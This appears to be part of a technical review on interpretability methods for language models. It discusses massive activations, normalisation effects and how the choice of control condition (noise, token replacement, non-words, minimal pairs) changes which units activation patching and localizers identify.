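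Researchers agree less about what causes massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, after which their direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier in the year holds for only a few models, and proposes that one particular channel triggers the activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* says that earlier accounts do not explain what determines the size of the activations or why they appear in one coordinate rather than another.

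At least some outlier dimensions have an identifiable function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that in the last layer of many models, these dimensions favour the prediction of frequent words, and the other dimensions counteract them when a rarer word fits the context. A localizer could select such a unit even though it isn't specific to the capability, and ablating it could still impair the model, which complicates any ablation test.

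### What the next block receives

A uniform rescaling may have no effect on the next block at all, because the normalisation layer in between removes it. Let $h$ be a residual-stream vector with $D$ coordinates, and $g_j$ RMSNorm's learned constant for coordinate $j$. If the control multiplies the whole vector by $s$, the factor cancels:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(sh)_j = g_j\,\frac{s h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_k (s h_k)^2}} = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_k h_k^2}} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j$$

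The same is true of LayerNorm, apart from a tiny constant that both variants add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A localizer that records raw block outputs, as AlKhamissi and colleagues' does, measures them before normalisation, so it can register a difference that the next block never receives. After the last block, only a normalisation layer and a linear step remain before the model's predictions, so a pure rescaling there would leave the predictions unchanged.

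Earlier in the network, a rescaling can still have an indirect effect, because the model normalises only the copy of the residual stream that a block uses. The stream itself keeps its scale, and the block adds its output $F$ to it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

After a rescaling, the block receives the same normalised vector and so adds the same $F$. The result is $sh + F$, whereas a complete rescaling would have given $s(h + F)$. When $s$ is below one, $F$ has more weight relative to what earlier blocks contributed. If $F$ is at right angles to $h$ and a fifth as long, shrinking $h$ by 15% changes the direction of the new vector by about 2 degrees. The next block receives this small change, and over dozens of blocks such changes could accumulate or partly cancel.

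An uneven change of scale can have a larger effect, especially if it involves an outlier dimension. Suppose one outlier coordinate accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length, and the control shrinks it by 15% but leaves the others unchanged. Only that unit differs in the raw activations. But the root mean square also falls by about 13%, so normalisation makes every other coordinate about 15% larger than in the intact condition and leaves the outlier only about 2% smaller.

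The learned constants can further reduce the outlier's own contribution. In a model that Qiu and colleagues trained, most of these constants were close to 1, but the one for the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004. The next block therefore receives little of the outlier directly, but the outlier still rescales all the other coordinates. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rescaling is its main function. A localizer on raw outputs could thus select the one unit that the next block hardly uses and miss the change in the thousands of others.

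Evidence suggests that changes in the divisor matter in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed when estimating each attention head's direct effect on the prediction. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were wrong by an average of about half the size of the true effects.

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, with a small loss in accuracy. In these models, the factor $s$ would not cancel, and the next block would receive the rescaled vector. Running a localizer on both versions of GPT-2 could therefore help show how much the usual normalisation protects later blocks from a change of scale. The comparison would not be exact, because the fine-tuning also penalised differences in scale between token positions.

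### Changed attention and different final tokens

Normalisation offers less protection when the control shifts activations by a constant amount. One possible cause is a change in attention to the first token. Suppose a head gives this token a weight $a$, its value vector is $v_1$, and the weighted average of the other value vectors is $\bar{v}$. The head's output is $a v_1 + (1-a)\bar{v}$. If the control changes $a$ to $a'$ but leaves the relative weights of the other tokens alone, the output changes by

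$$(a' - a)(v_1 - \bar{v})$$

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is short, so the change comes mainly from $\bar{v}$. For example, if the weight on the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the contribution of the other tokens triples. The part of this change that is common to all stimuli adds a constant offset to the units the head writes to.

With 240 stimuli per condition, an offset of half a standard deviation gives a t of about 5.5, the same as a real response of that size. An offset generally changes the direction of the residual stream, so normalisation doesn't remove it and it reaches later blocks. The resulting selectivity may still be false, since the attention head may have changed its attention only because the input was odd. Random tokens weaken attention sinks in some models, but this isn't enough to tell how large an offset a list of non-words would cause.

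If the localizer uses only the final position, a different final token may cause an even larger difference. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines can carry massive activations like those of the first token. In early blocks, such a token attends mostly to itself, so its state resembles that of a first token, which has nothing else to attend to. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports extreme values on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. If the sentences end in a full stop and the lists of non-words do not, the activations of a few units could differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands because of punctuation alone.

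Such a difference would also appear on the list many times. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations arise in the second block and last until late in the network, so they appear in the outputs of about 29 of its 32 blocks. Because each block's output counts separately, three affected dimensions would yield about 87 units, nearly 7% of a list of the top 1% of the model's 131,072 units.

In some models, extreme values also arise later in the text and deeper in the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found tokens in several Qwen model families that behave normally until the middle blocks and then reach norms at least ten times the average. These tokens carry little meaning and can occur at any position. The effect may be rare in twelve-word stimuli, because Wong and colleagues studied long reasoning texts and their examples appear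 more than a thousand tokens in. It is more relevant to localizers that use long passages.

### Why the list always fills and why it replicates

A top-k cut fills its list even from pure noise, but the t values in the top 1% would then start at only about 2.3 and would fail a strict correction for multiple testing. Under a 15% rescaling, every unit with $m/d$ above about 2.8 would be expected to pass even the Bonferroni correction. If at least 1% of units had ratios that high, the cut would return a full list of highly significant units even if none of them were selective for the capability.

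A network-wide shift can also distort measures that count significant units. To compare layers, AlKhamissi and colleagues computed an index from the units that remained significant after a correction for false discoveries. This correction limits the share of findings due to chance, but it doesn't remove differences caused by a consistent rescaling. A layer with many steady units could therefore have a high index only because the control changed the scale of its activations.

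New stimuli from the same two conditions don't solve the problem either. The expected t depends on $m/d$, $s$ and $n$, which would all be the same for another 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words of the same kind. The unit in the first example would again have a t of about 8.9, usually within two points either way. Two independent samples would also produce largely the same list, because the ranking follows a stable property of the units.

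AlKhamissi and colleagues used one set of stimuli to find their language units and another to measure the units' responses. The units again responded more to sentences than to non-words, but a consistent effect of unnaturalness would produce the same result. Their comparisons with scrambled sentences, arithmetic equations and computer code are more informative on this point because they change the control.

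## Evidence that an unnatural control changes which components are found

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the closest direct test of whether an unnatural control changes which components researchers find. It compared noisy controls with ordinary ones on the same tasks, using activation patching rather than a localizer. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another to measure how much the output changes. The largest model tested had only 6 billion parameters, but later work has mostly been less direct.

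### The original result with noise

Activation patching needs three runs:

1. Run the network on an intact prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a control prompt, for which it should no longer answer "Paris".
3. Run it on the control prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored value from the intact run.

If the replacement makes "Paris" likely again, the component carries information that the network uses for the answer. Repeating step 3 for every component shows where patching has the largest effect.

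One measure of the effect is the rise in the probability of "Paris" between steps 2 and 3. Another is based on the logit difference (LD), which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, such as "Rome". Zhang and Nanda's version is 0 if patching achieves nothing and 1 if it fully restores the intact result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{control}}}{LD_{\text{intact}} - LD_{\text{control}}}$$

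The result they re-examined came from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which called its version of the method causal tracing. Meng and colleagues made the control by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Eiffel Tower" in this example). The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut GPT-2 XL's average probability for the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

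Meng and colleagues then restored feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, ten consecutive layers at a time. The effect peaked in the middle layers, at 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject. They found a similar pattern with uniform noise, noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise on one additional token. But all these controls were noisy, so we can't tell from them what an ordinary control would do.

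### An ordinary control for the same facts

Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject of each prompt with a similar one of the same token length. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" became "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They built 145 such pairs from the earlier study's prompts and used each prompt as both the intact input and the control, so the two conditions were equally ordinary.

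In GPT-2 XL, restoring five feed-forward layers at a time gave a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise, but hardly any peak when it was corrupted by token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The gap appeared with both measures of the effect, and there was a similar gap in GPT-2 Large.

Patching layers in windows also contributed to the peak. With noise as the control and probability as the measure, patching five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as patching them one at a time and adding up the effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched single layers, neither control produced a strong peak in the middle of the network.

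It is hard to tell which map is correct because there is no independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores a fact. Successful edits to the model's weights don't show which map is correct either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) notes that earlier work found the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies.

### Attention heads for tracking names

A second task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out in detail which attention heads GPT-2 Small uses for this task, which gave Zhang and Nanda a better reference point for their findings.

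They either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary". The replacement makes an ordinary sentence whose correct ending is "John". They averaged the effect of patching each head over 500 prompts and listed the heads whose average effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. The table also includes a measure based on KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the intact run. Head 9.6 is head 6 in block 9, counting from zero.

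| Measure | Control | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
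| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The lists differ for every measure, although the logit difference lists differ only by head 3.0. Every head in the table is in the group that Wang and colleagues had identified, so noise didn't make irrelevant heads look important here.

Head 11.10 is missing from one row because the probability of "Mary" started too low, not because the control was unnatural. After replacement, the probability was only 0.03, so patching a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. That limit is barely past the cut-off of −0.027, which head 11.10 missed with a score of −0.022. With noise, the probability started at 0.13, so a harmful head could lower it by more.

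Head 0.10 is a more serious anomaly, and the clearest case in the study of an unnatural control reversing a component's apparent role. In ordinary sentences, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model answer. With noise, however, it counted as harmful on two of the measures, and its effect on logit difference was also negative, though smaller. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. The head is in the first block, so it receives the noisy embedding directly, which may explain the disruption.

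The choice of words to change affected the results more than the choice between noise and replacement. When the first "John" and "Mary" were altered instead of the second "John", both controls produced the same list for logit difference: helpful heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and harmful heads 10.7 and 11.10. Two of the three helpful heads had been missing from all the earlier lists.

### Signs that noise disrupts the network

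Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are name movers, which copy the name they attend to into the answer. In intact prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement switched the correct answer to the other name, and the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names switched. With noise, they split their attention between the names, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

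Zhang and Nanda think this split shows that noise removes information and also disrupts how the heads normally work. But a head that works normally might also split its attention if it no longer receives information about which name occurred twice.

A further patching experiment provides stronger evidence. The S-inhibition heads largely determine which name the name movers attend to. Restoring their values from the intact run brought the effect on logit difference to 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. If noise had only removed the information these heads carry, restoring them should have worked about as well in both cases. Noise seems to have also altered something else that the name movers depend on.

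### Results on other tasks

Noise also gave messier results in a four-layer model that completes a Python function's documentation. With logit difference, token replacement identified four heads at the last position, while noise identified seven helpful heads and four harmful ones. But both controls identified heads 3.0 and 3.6 with every measure, and earlier work had found that these two heads directly move the required name into the answer.

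For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 45, the results from the two controls differed more. With logit difference as the metric, the replacement control gave five heads and the noise control gave eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads found with replacement matched those in earlier studies, but this agreement is not fully independent because those studies also made their controls by replacing the last two digits of the year with 01.

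Arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern from factual recall. Zhang and Nanda gave the model two solved examples and then a third problem, and patched single feed-forward layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with other random numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise did, by a factor of up to four. The two controls nearly agreed for multiplication. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the task, so no fixed correction could convert results obtained with noise into those an ordinary control would give.

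### How far the explanation goes

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible because they suspect that noise gives the network's layers inputs unlike anything in training. They call their evidence for this explanation tentative. They think noise could conceivably lead to illusory results, but say they are not claiming that results obtained with it are illusory or overly inflated.

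Some of the differences may instead arise because noise and replacement remove different amounts of content. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so replacing one with the other keeps the information that the sentence is about a landmark, while noise may remove it. A component that recognises landmarks could then matter under noise but not under replacement, even if noise disrupted nothing else. This probably doesn't explain all of the differences, because the gap in factual recall also appears with logit difference, which cancels any boost a component gives equally to both answers. Still, changing the control can change both the capability part $C_i$ and the unnaturalness part $U_i$ of the earlier equation.

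Chance and prompt wording can also change the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that importance scores vary from input to input even when researchers measure them exactly, and that a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into different lists of components. A difference of one head, as in the logit-difference rows above, is therefore weak evidence that the control matters, unless two samples of prompts with the same control give more similar lists. The developers of *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Eiffel Tower's location through three differently worded prompts and found it in layers 12, 16 and 20.

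Patching can also produce unusual activations even when the control input is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one activation, $(r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of another, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found such departures in real models with several common methods. They stress that departures can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation has moved.

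### Later comparisons

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, extended the comparison by repeating causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a learned constant in place of the subject's embeddings. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made more of the network appear important. For feed-forward layers, however, Zhang and Nanda had found a sharper peak with noise than with replacement.

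The constant isn't an ordinary input either. Li and Janson trained it to make restoration as successful as possible, which probably accounts for some of the higher peak, even though they tested it on separate prompts. But this training doesn't explain why the middle layers scored lower.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) tested models that process both images and text, comparing noisy images with pairs of ordinary images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. In BLIP and LLaVA, noise highlighted only the last feed-forward layers, while the image pairs highlighted middle ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues favour the image-pair result partly because other studies also found middle layers important, but one of those studies, by Meng and colleagues, relied on noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues also say that Zhang and Nanda demonstrated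 that noise can produce "illusory" results, which is a stronger claim than Zhang and Nanda's paper makes.

Two studies found that their main results held under different controls. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a protein model. All of them recovered a shared core of components for detecting repeated sequences, though some methods' lists needed more components to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a noisy image, a plain black image and a plain white image as controls for Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about position and relations, patching restored the correct answer in about 95% to 97% of cases with every image. For recognition questions, the rate was 82% with the noisy image and 92% with the plain ones. All three images are unnatural, and the experiment patched every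 layer together, so this is weak evidence about whether researchers would find different components with an ordinary control.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats the control as one of several defensible choices in an analysis, along with the prompt wording and the size threshold. In one model and one task, the resulting sets of components differed considerably but were more stable than random sets of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42). This result doesn't isolate the effect of the control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) nonetheless calls the choice of control consequential, citing earlier work. Researchers continue to use the original noise, as in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which sets it at three standard deviations.

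### From patching to ranking units

Patching measures an effect on the output, while a localizer measures only a difference in activation. A standard approximation relates the two. Let $a_i(I)$ and $a_i(N)$ be unit $i$'s activation on an intact prompt and its control, and $g_i$ the rate at which the output measure changes with that unit in the control run. If the change is small, the effect of patching the unit is about

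$$g_i\,\left[a_i(I) - a_i(N)\right]$$

A localizer's t value depends on the difference in brackets but not on $g_i$. An unnatural control can distort patching results by changing either the difference or $g_i$, but it distorts a localizer's ranking only through the activations. Therefore, neither the factor of two to five from factual recall nor the direction of the error for head 0.10 applies to t values.

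In another respect, a localizer is more vulnerable than patching. If a control shifts a unit that has no influence on the output, $g_i$ is zero and patching assigns the unit no importance, but the localizer may still rank it at the top.

In both methods, the control may change how the network processes its input. Zhang and Nanda's noise alters the embeddings of a few tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt and its length unchanged, whereas the nonsense in most localizers is a list of non-words, which is unusual throughout and often has more tokens than the text it is compared with.

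## Choosing a control that stays close to ordinary input

The more closely a control resembles ordinary text, the fewer irrelevant changes it should cause in the network. But it must also remove the content under study, and these aims often conflict. A string of non-words removes much of the content but also causes many irrelevant changes. A sentence with one wrong word causes few, but the network may still use the capability under study to process it.

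### One sentence under seven controls

The table applies seven controls, ordered from least to most natural, to the sentence "The glass is on the table." The token counts are for the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". The counts assume that these splits also hold in the middle of a sentence, and that common words and the full stop take one token each.

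| Control | Example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact sentence) | The glass is on the table. | 7 |
| Random characters | Txq zvkwp jf qd xhb wrzkc. | 8 to 26 |
| Random tokens | itter, arg, listen, mes, ipe, gl, etta | 7 |
| Non-word list | silargloipe mesetta mavinchi enfi troganerio malvite. | about 13 to 25 |
| Shuffled words | On table the is glass the. | 7 |
| Jabberwocky | The silargloipe is on the mesetta. | 11 |
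| Real-word swap | The month is on the reason. | 7 |
| Minimal pair | The glass are on the table. | 7 |

The 26 random characters can make at most 26 tokens. The range for the non-word list assumes two to four tokens per non-word. The random tokens must enter the network as token IDs, because the tokenizer might split the same letters differently if they were entered as text.

Anyone running a localizer should repeat the token count with the tokenizer of the network under study. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers on text from eight domains and found that token counts for the same text varied considerably. Tokenizers can also split real words, as GPT-4o's does when it divides "glitter" into "gl" and "itter".

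The next table lists what each control removes, what else it changes, and the strongest claim that a difference from the intact sentence could support.

| Control | Removes | Also changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Words, grammar, meaning, normal spelling | Number and frequency of tokens, surprisal almost everywhere | The unit distinguishes text from noise |
| Random tokens | Grammar, sentence meaning, most whole words | Frequency of tokens (many are rare), every transition between them | The unit depends on some structure in the token sequence |
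| Non-word list | Word meaning, grammar, sentence meaning | Number of tokens, familiarity of their order, often the final token | The unit distinguishes sentences from non-words |
| Shuffled words | Grammar, sentence meaning | Surprisal of most words, sometimes the final token | The unit depends on word order or on what it conveys |
| Jabberwocky | Word meaning, sentence meaning | Number of tokens and familiarity of their order in the content slots | The unit depends on known content words |
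| Real-word swap | Sensible combinations of meanings | Surprisal of content words, sometimes how often a topic occurs | The unit depends on content words fitting together |
| Minimal pair | One feature, such as agreement | Surprisal at or near the altered word | The unit is sensitive to that feature |

The inputs are ordered by how much they look like ordinary text, and activations may not shift in the same order. Shuffled words and Jabberwocky (named after Lewis Carroll's poem) are especially hard to rank because they preserve different features of ordinary text. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020), which used both with Dutch listeners, describes word lists as having word meaning but no grammar or sentence meaning, and Jabberwocky as having grammar but neither kind of meaning.

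### Non-words as words and in sentences

Non-words may carry some meaning. The "etta" in "mesetta" is an Italian diminutive ending. In one of the experiments that Chen and colleagues re-used, 60 Italian speakers chose which of two non-words was closer in meaning to a real word. Their choices matched those of a simple model based on letter sequences 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

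Five language models did much worse at matching the human choices, with agreement ranging from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one result was significantly above chance. This suggests that language models pick up less of the meaning that people find in non-words. If so, a non-word control may remove word meaning more thoroughly for a network than for a human reader. But the models might have associated the non-words with other meanings, and four of the five were trained mainly on English.

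Token counts are easier to match. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) built non-words by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words while keeping each token in its usual position, so that "ing" from "directing" remained an ending. About 53% of the real words had two tokens, 37% had three and the rest had four. Language models could still distinguish the real words from these non-words, so matching the tokens doesn't make the non-words ordinary. The method also excludes single-token words such as "glass" and "table".

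Jabberwocky keeps more of the sentence intact. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) added regular English endings to plausible non-words and substituted them for real words with the same detailed part of speech, replacing a plural noun with a plural non-word, for example. They trained probes, small models that predict a property from activations, to recover the grammatical links between words in ordinary sentences. When they tested one type of probe on Jabberwocky, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

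Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had relied partly on meaning. They also allow that the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than in the language models. Unfamiliar token sequences could also have caused it by disturbing the activations, even if the probes ignored meaning. Repeating the test with real words in the content slots would help separate these explanations.

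*Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) used real words in nonsense sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". The stated reason was to avoid possible instability from tokens absent from the model's training data. The same concern about off-distribution inputs applies to localizers.

### Swapping real words and checking the software

To make a real-word swap, a researcher labels each word with its part of speech and replaces the content words with others that have the same label. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels that distinguish plural from singular nouns and past from present verbs. It shuffles the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs within each label and leaves function words and punctuation in place. The result keeps the grammar, but the content words no longer make sense together.

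A swap can still change more than intended, as Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) found in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*. They used features from a vision model and a language model to predict two people's fMRI responses to photographs. The language model received either short captions or longer spoken descriptions of the same photographs. They measured how much adding the visual features to the text features improved the predictions.

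Roughly matching the texts for length reversed one result. In brain areas selective for places, adding visual features raised the correlation more when they were combined with one caption than with a spoken description, by 0.012 in one person and 0.015 in the other. But the caption averaged 10.4 words and the description 41.3. With four captions joined together, visual features raised the correlation less than they did with the description, by 0.031 and 0.023. Joining captions also combines several writers' accounts and repeats information, so length may not be the only cause.

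Nadolskis and colleagues used scrambled captions to test whether such differences depended on what the text said about the image. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals with words from the same dataset, sampled in proportion to their frequency and matched by detailed part of speech where possible. For example, a caption about a black dog running beneath a blue sky became one about a silver table jumping beneath a green sea.

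This changed how often the text mentioned people. The table shows the percentage of texts containing at least one word such as "man", "girl" or "people".

| Text | Intact | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| One caption | 33% | 28% |
| Four captions | 44% | 70% |
| Spoken description | 47% | 51% |

Captions of the same photograph tend to agree on whether it contains a person. The scramble kept the overall vocabulary roughly the same but destroyed this agreement by drawing each replacement separately, which explains most of the jump for four captions. If each scrambled caption has an independent 28% chance of including a person word, the chance that at least one of four does is $1 - 0.72^4 \approx 73\%$, close to the observed 70%.

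The same thing could happen in a localizer that uses long passages. If a story mentions a glass five times, drawing a new noun for each mention would replace it with up to five different nouns, and the control would have less repetition than the story. Using the same replacement throughout the passage would avoid this.

Nadolskis and colleagues also tested whether the text processing itself affected the results. Their software split each text into words and then rejoined them, which can alter spacing or punctuation. As a reconstruction control, they did this to the original texts without replacing any words. For single captions, the measured contribution of vision changed by at most 0.00012, far less than the shifts of 0.030 to 0.050 from matching the lengths.

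Researchers running localizers should make the same check, because small changes in spacing can affect localizers more. In many tokenizers, a space before the full stop changes the last token, where many localizers record activations. Comparing the original and reconstructed sentences should find no more units than expected by chance.

Scrambling didn't remove every difference between captions and descriptions. In areas selective for faces and bodies, the differences were generally at least as large as before, even though the texts no longer described the right images. In place areas, the difference reversed again. The number of determiners ("a", "the") alone could predict some of the response there, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16. These results concern brain predictions, not units in a language model, but they show that the properties a control preserves can produce a sizeable contrast.

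### Minimal pairs and agreement units

Minimal pairs keep the control closest to ordinary input. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each. They kept the top 1% of units for each phenomenon and compared the lists.

Three groups of phenomena involve agreement. A determiner must match its noun ("this glass", not "these glass"), a verb must match its subject, and a pronoun such as "herself" must match the person it refers to. The table gives the average percentage of units that two phenomena share when they are in the same group, when they are in different agreement groups, and when only one of them involves agreement. Two phenomena would share 1% by chance.

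| Type of agreement | Same group | Other agreement groups | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject and verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that different kinds of agreement draw on shared units, though lists from different agreement groups have at most about a quarter of their units in common.

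Ungrammatical sentences are also somewhat surprising, so the units might respond to how expected a sentence is rather than to agreement. On BLiMP, a model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so in every pair the model gets right, the ungrammatical sentence has the higher total surprisal.

The small overlaps suggest that general surprise explains only a small part of the lists. All 67 phenomena involve surprising errors, so units that respond to surprise in general should appear on most lists. But some pairs of lists share only 0.05% of their units, and no unit in any model appears on all 67. In Gemma, agreement lists for English and Chinese share an average of 2.22%. These figures don't rule out the possibility that surprise affects different units depending on the language or the type of error.

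In another, less reassuring comparison, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked about 1,000 pairs by hand to make sure the grammar was still correct. On average, 13.33% of the units in the agreement lists also distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between agreement groups, and infer that the units mainly capture grammar.

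But 13.33% is close to the lowest of those overlaps, 15.26%, and higher than any overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some agreement units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. The materials differ between these comparisons, so small differences in overlap are weak evidence.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether the units affect the models' judgments. They used half of each set of pairs to locate the units, ablated them, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across all phenomena and models.

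| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Top 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Top 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Top 1% set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The selected units mattered more in every case, but by only about two points in the last two rows. The advantage also varied between models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report average falls of 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral when they set the top 1% to zero, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Gemma and Mistral account for much of the overall result, since the other five models average about 3.9 points.

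### When a control is too close

To detect the error in "The glass are on the table", a network must still work out that "glass" is singular. Units that do this may respond equally to "The glass is on the table", in which case comparing the two sentences would miss them. The comparison is better suited to finding units that respond to whether the subject and verb agree than units that apply the agreement rule.

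If the control still engages the capability at a fraction $e$ of the intact level, the capability part of the measured difference shrinks from $C_i$ to $(1-e)C_i$. With 240 stimuli per condition, a $C_i$ of half a standard deviation gives a t of about 5.5 if the control doesn't engage the capability at all, but only about 0.5 if $e$ is 0.9. Restoring the original t would take 100 times as many stimuli, or 24,000 per condition.

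A paired test can recover some of this loss. It compares each sentence with its own control, so variation that the two share cancels out. If a unit has standard deviation $d$ in both conditions and its responses to the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_I - \bar{x}_N}{d\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, t returns to about 5.5 for the same 240 pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the unpaired Welch test, which doesn't benefit from the close match between their sentences. But pairing is also risky, because it makes a small but consistent effect of surprise just as easy to detect.

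*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of close control to look for units involved in reasoning about other people's minds. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records an offer of 1 euro and Ben rejects it. In the intact condition, the story is followed by a question about what Ben believes, while in the control the same story is followed by a question about how much money he ends up with.

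The story text is the same in both conditions, so its vocabulary and length can't explain a difference. But a model might infer Ben's beliefs while processing the story, whatever question follows, and the comparison would then miss some or all of the units involved. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer and compared them with a paired test. The units they selected usually distinguished the two conditions in at least nine of ten tests on held-out stimuli, so even a very close control can leave a reliable difference. Part of that difference could come from the wording of the questions.

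### Choosing two controls

A researcher should first state which content the units supposedly process, then choose the control that removes this content while staying closest to ordinary input. The researcher should also add a second control with different likely faults. If a unit responds more to the intact input than to both controls, its apparent selectivity is less likely to result from a fault in either one.

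| Claimed content | Most natural control | Its main weakness | Second control | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "The glass are on the table." | Surprising, and may still call on agreement | "The glass stood on the table." | Changes the verb's meaning and tense |
| Combining word meanings | "The month is on the reason." | Unlikely words, and some meaning may still form | "On table the is glass the." | Also removes grammar |
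| Reasoning about beliefs | Same story, question about the outcome | Beliefs may matter while reading the story | Story about an outdated photograph | Different subject and vocabulary |

In the first row, "stood" helps because English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The sentence is ordinary and still has seven tokens by the earlier count. No ordinary input can serve as a control for language as a whole, so a researcher who uses non-words should claim only that the units distinguish sentences from non-words.

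A second control helps more when its errors overlap less with those of the first. Suppose each control falsely selects 2% of the units in a network of 131,072, or about 2,620. If the errors are independent, only about 52 units will pass both comparisons by mistake. If both controls disturb the same units, all 2,620 will pass. A list of non-words and a string of random characters would probably be closer to the second case.

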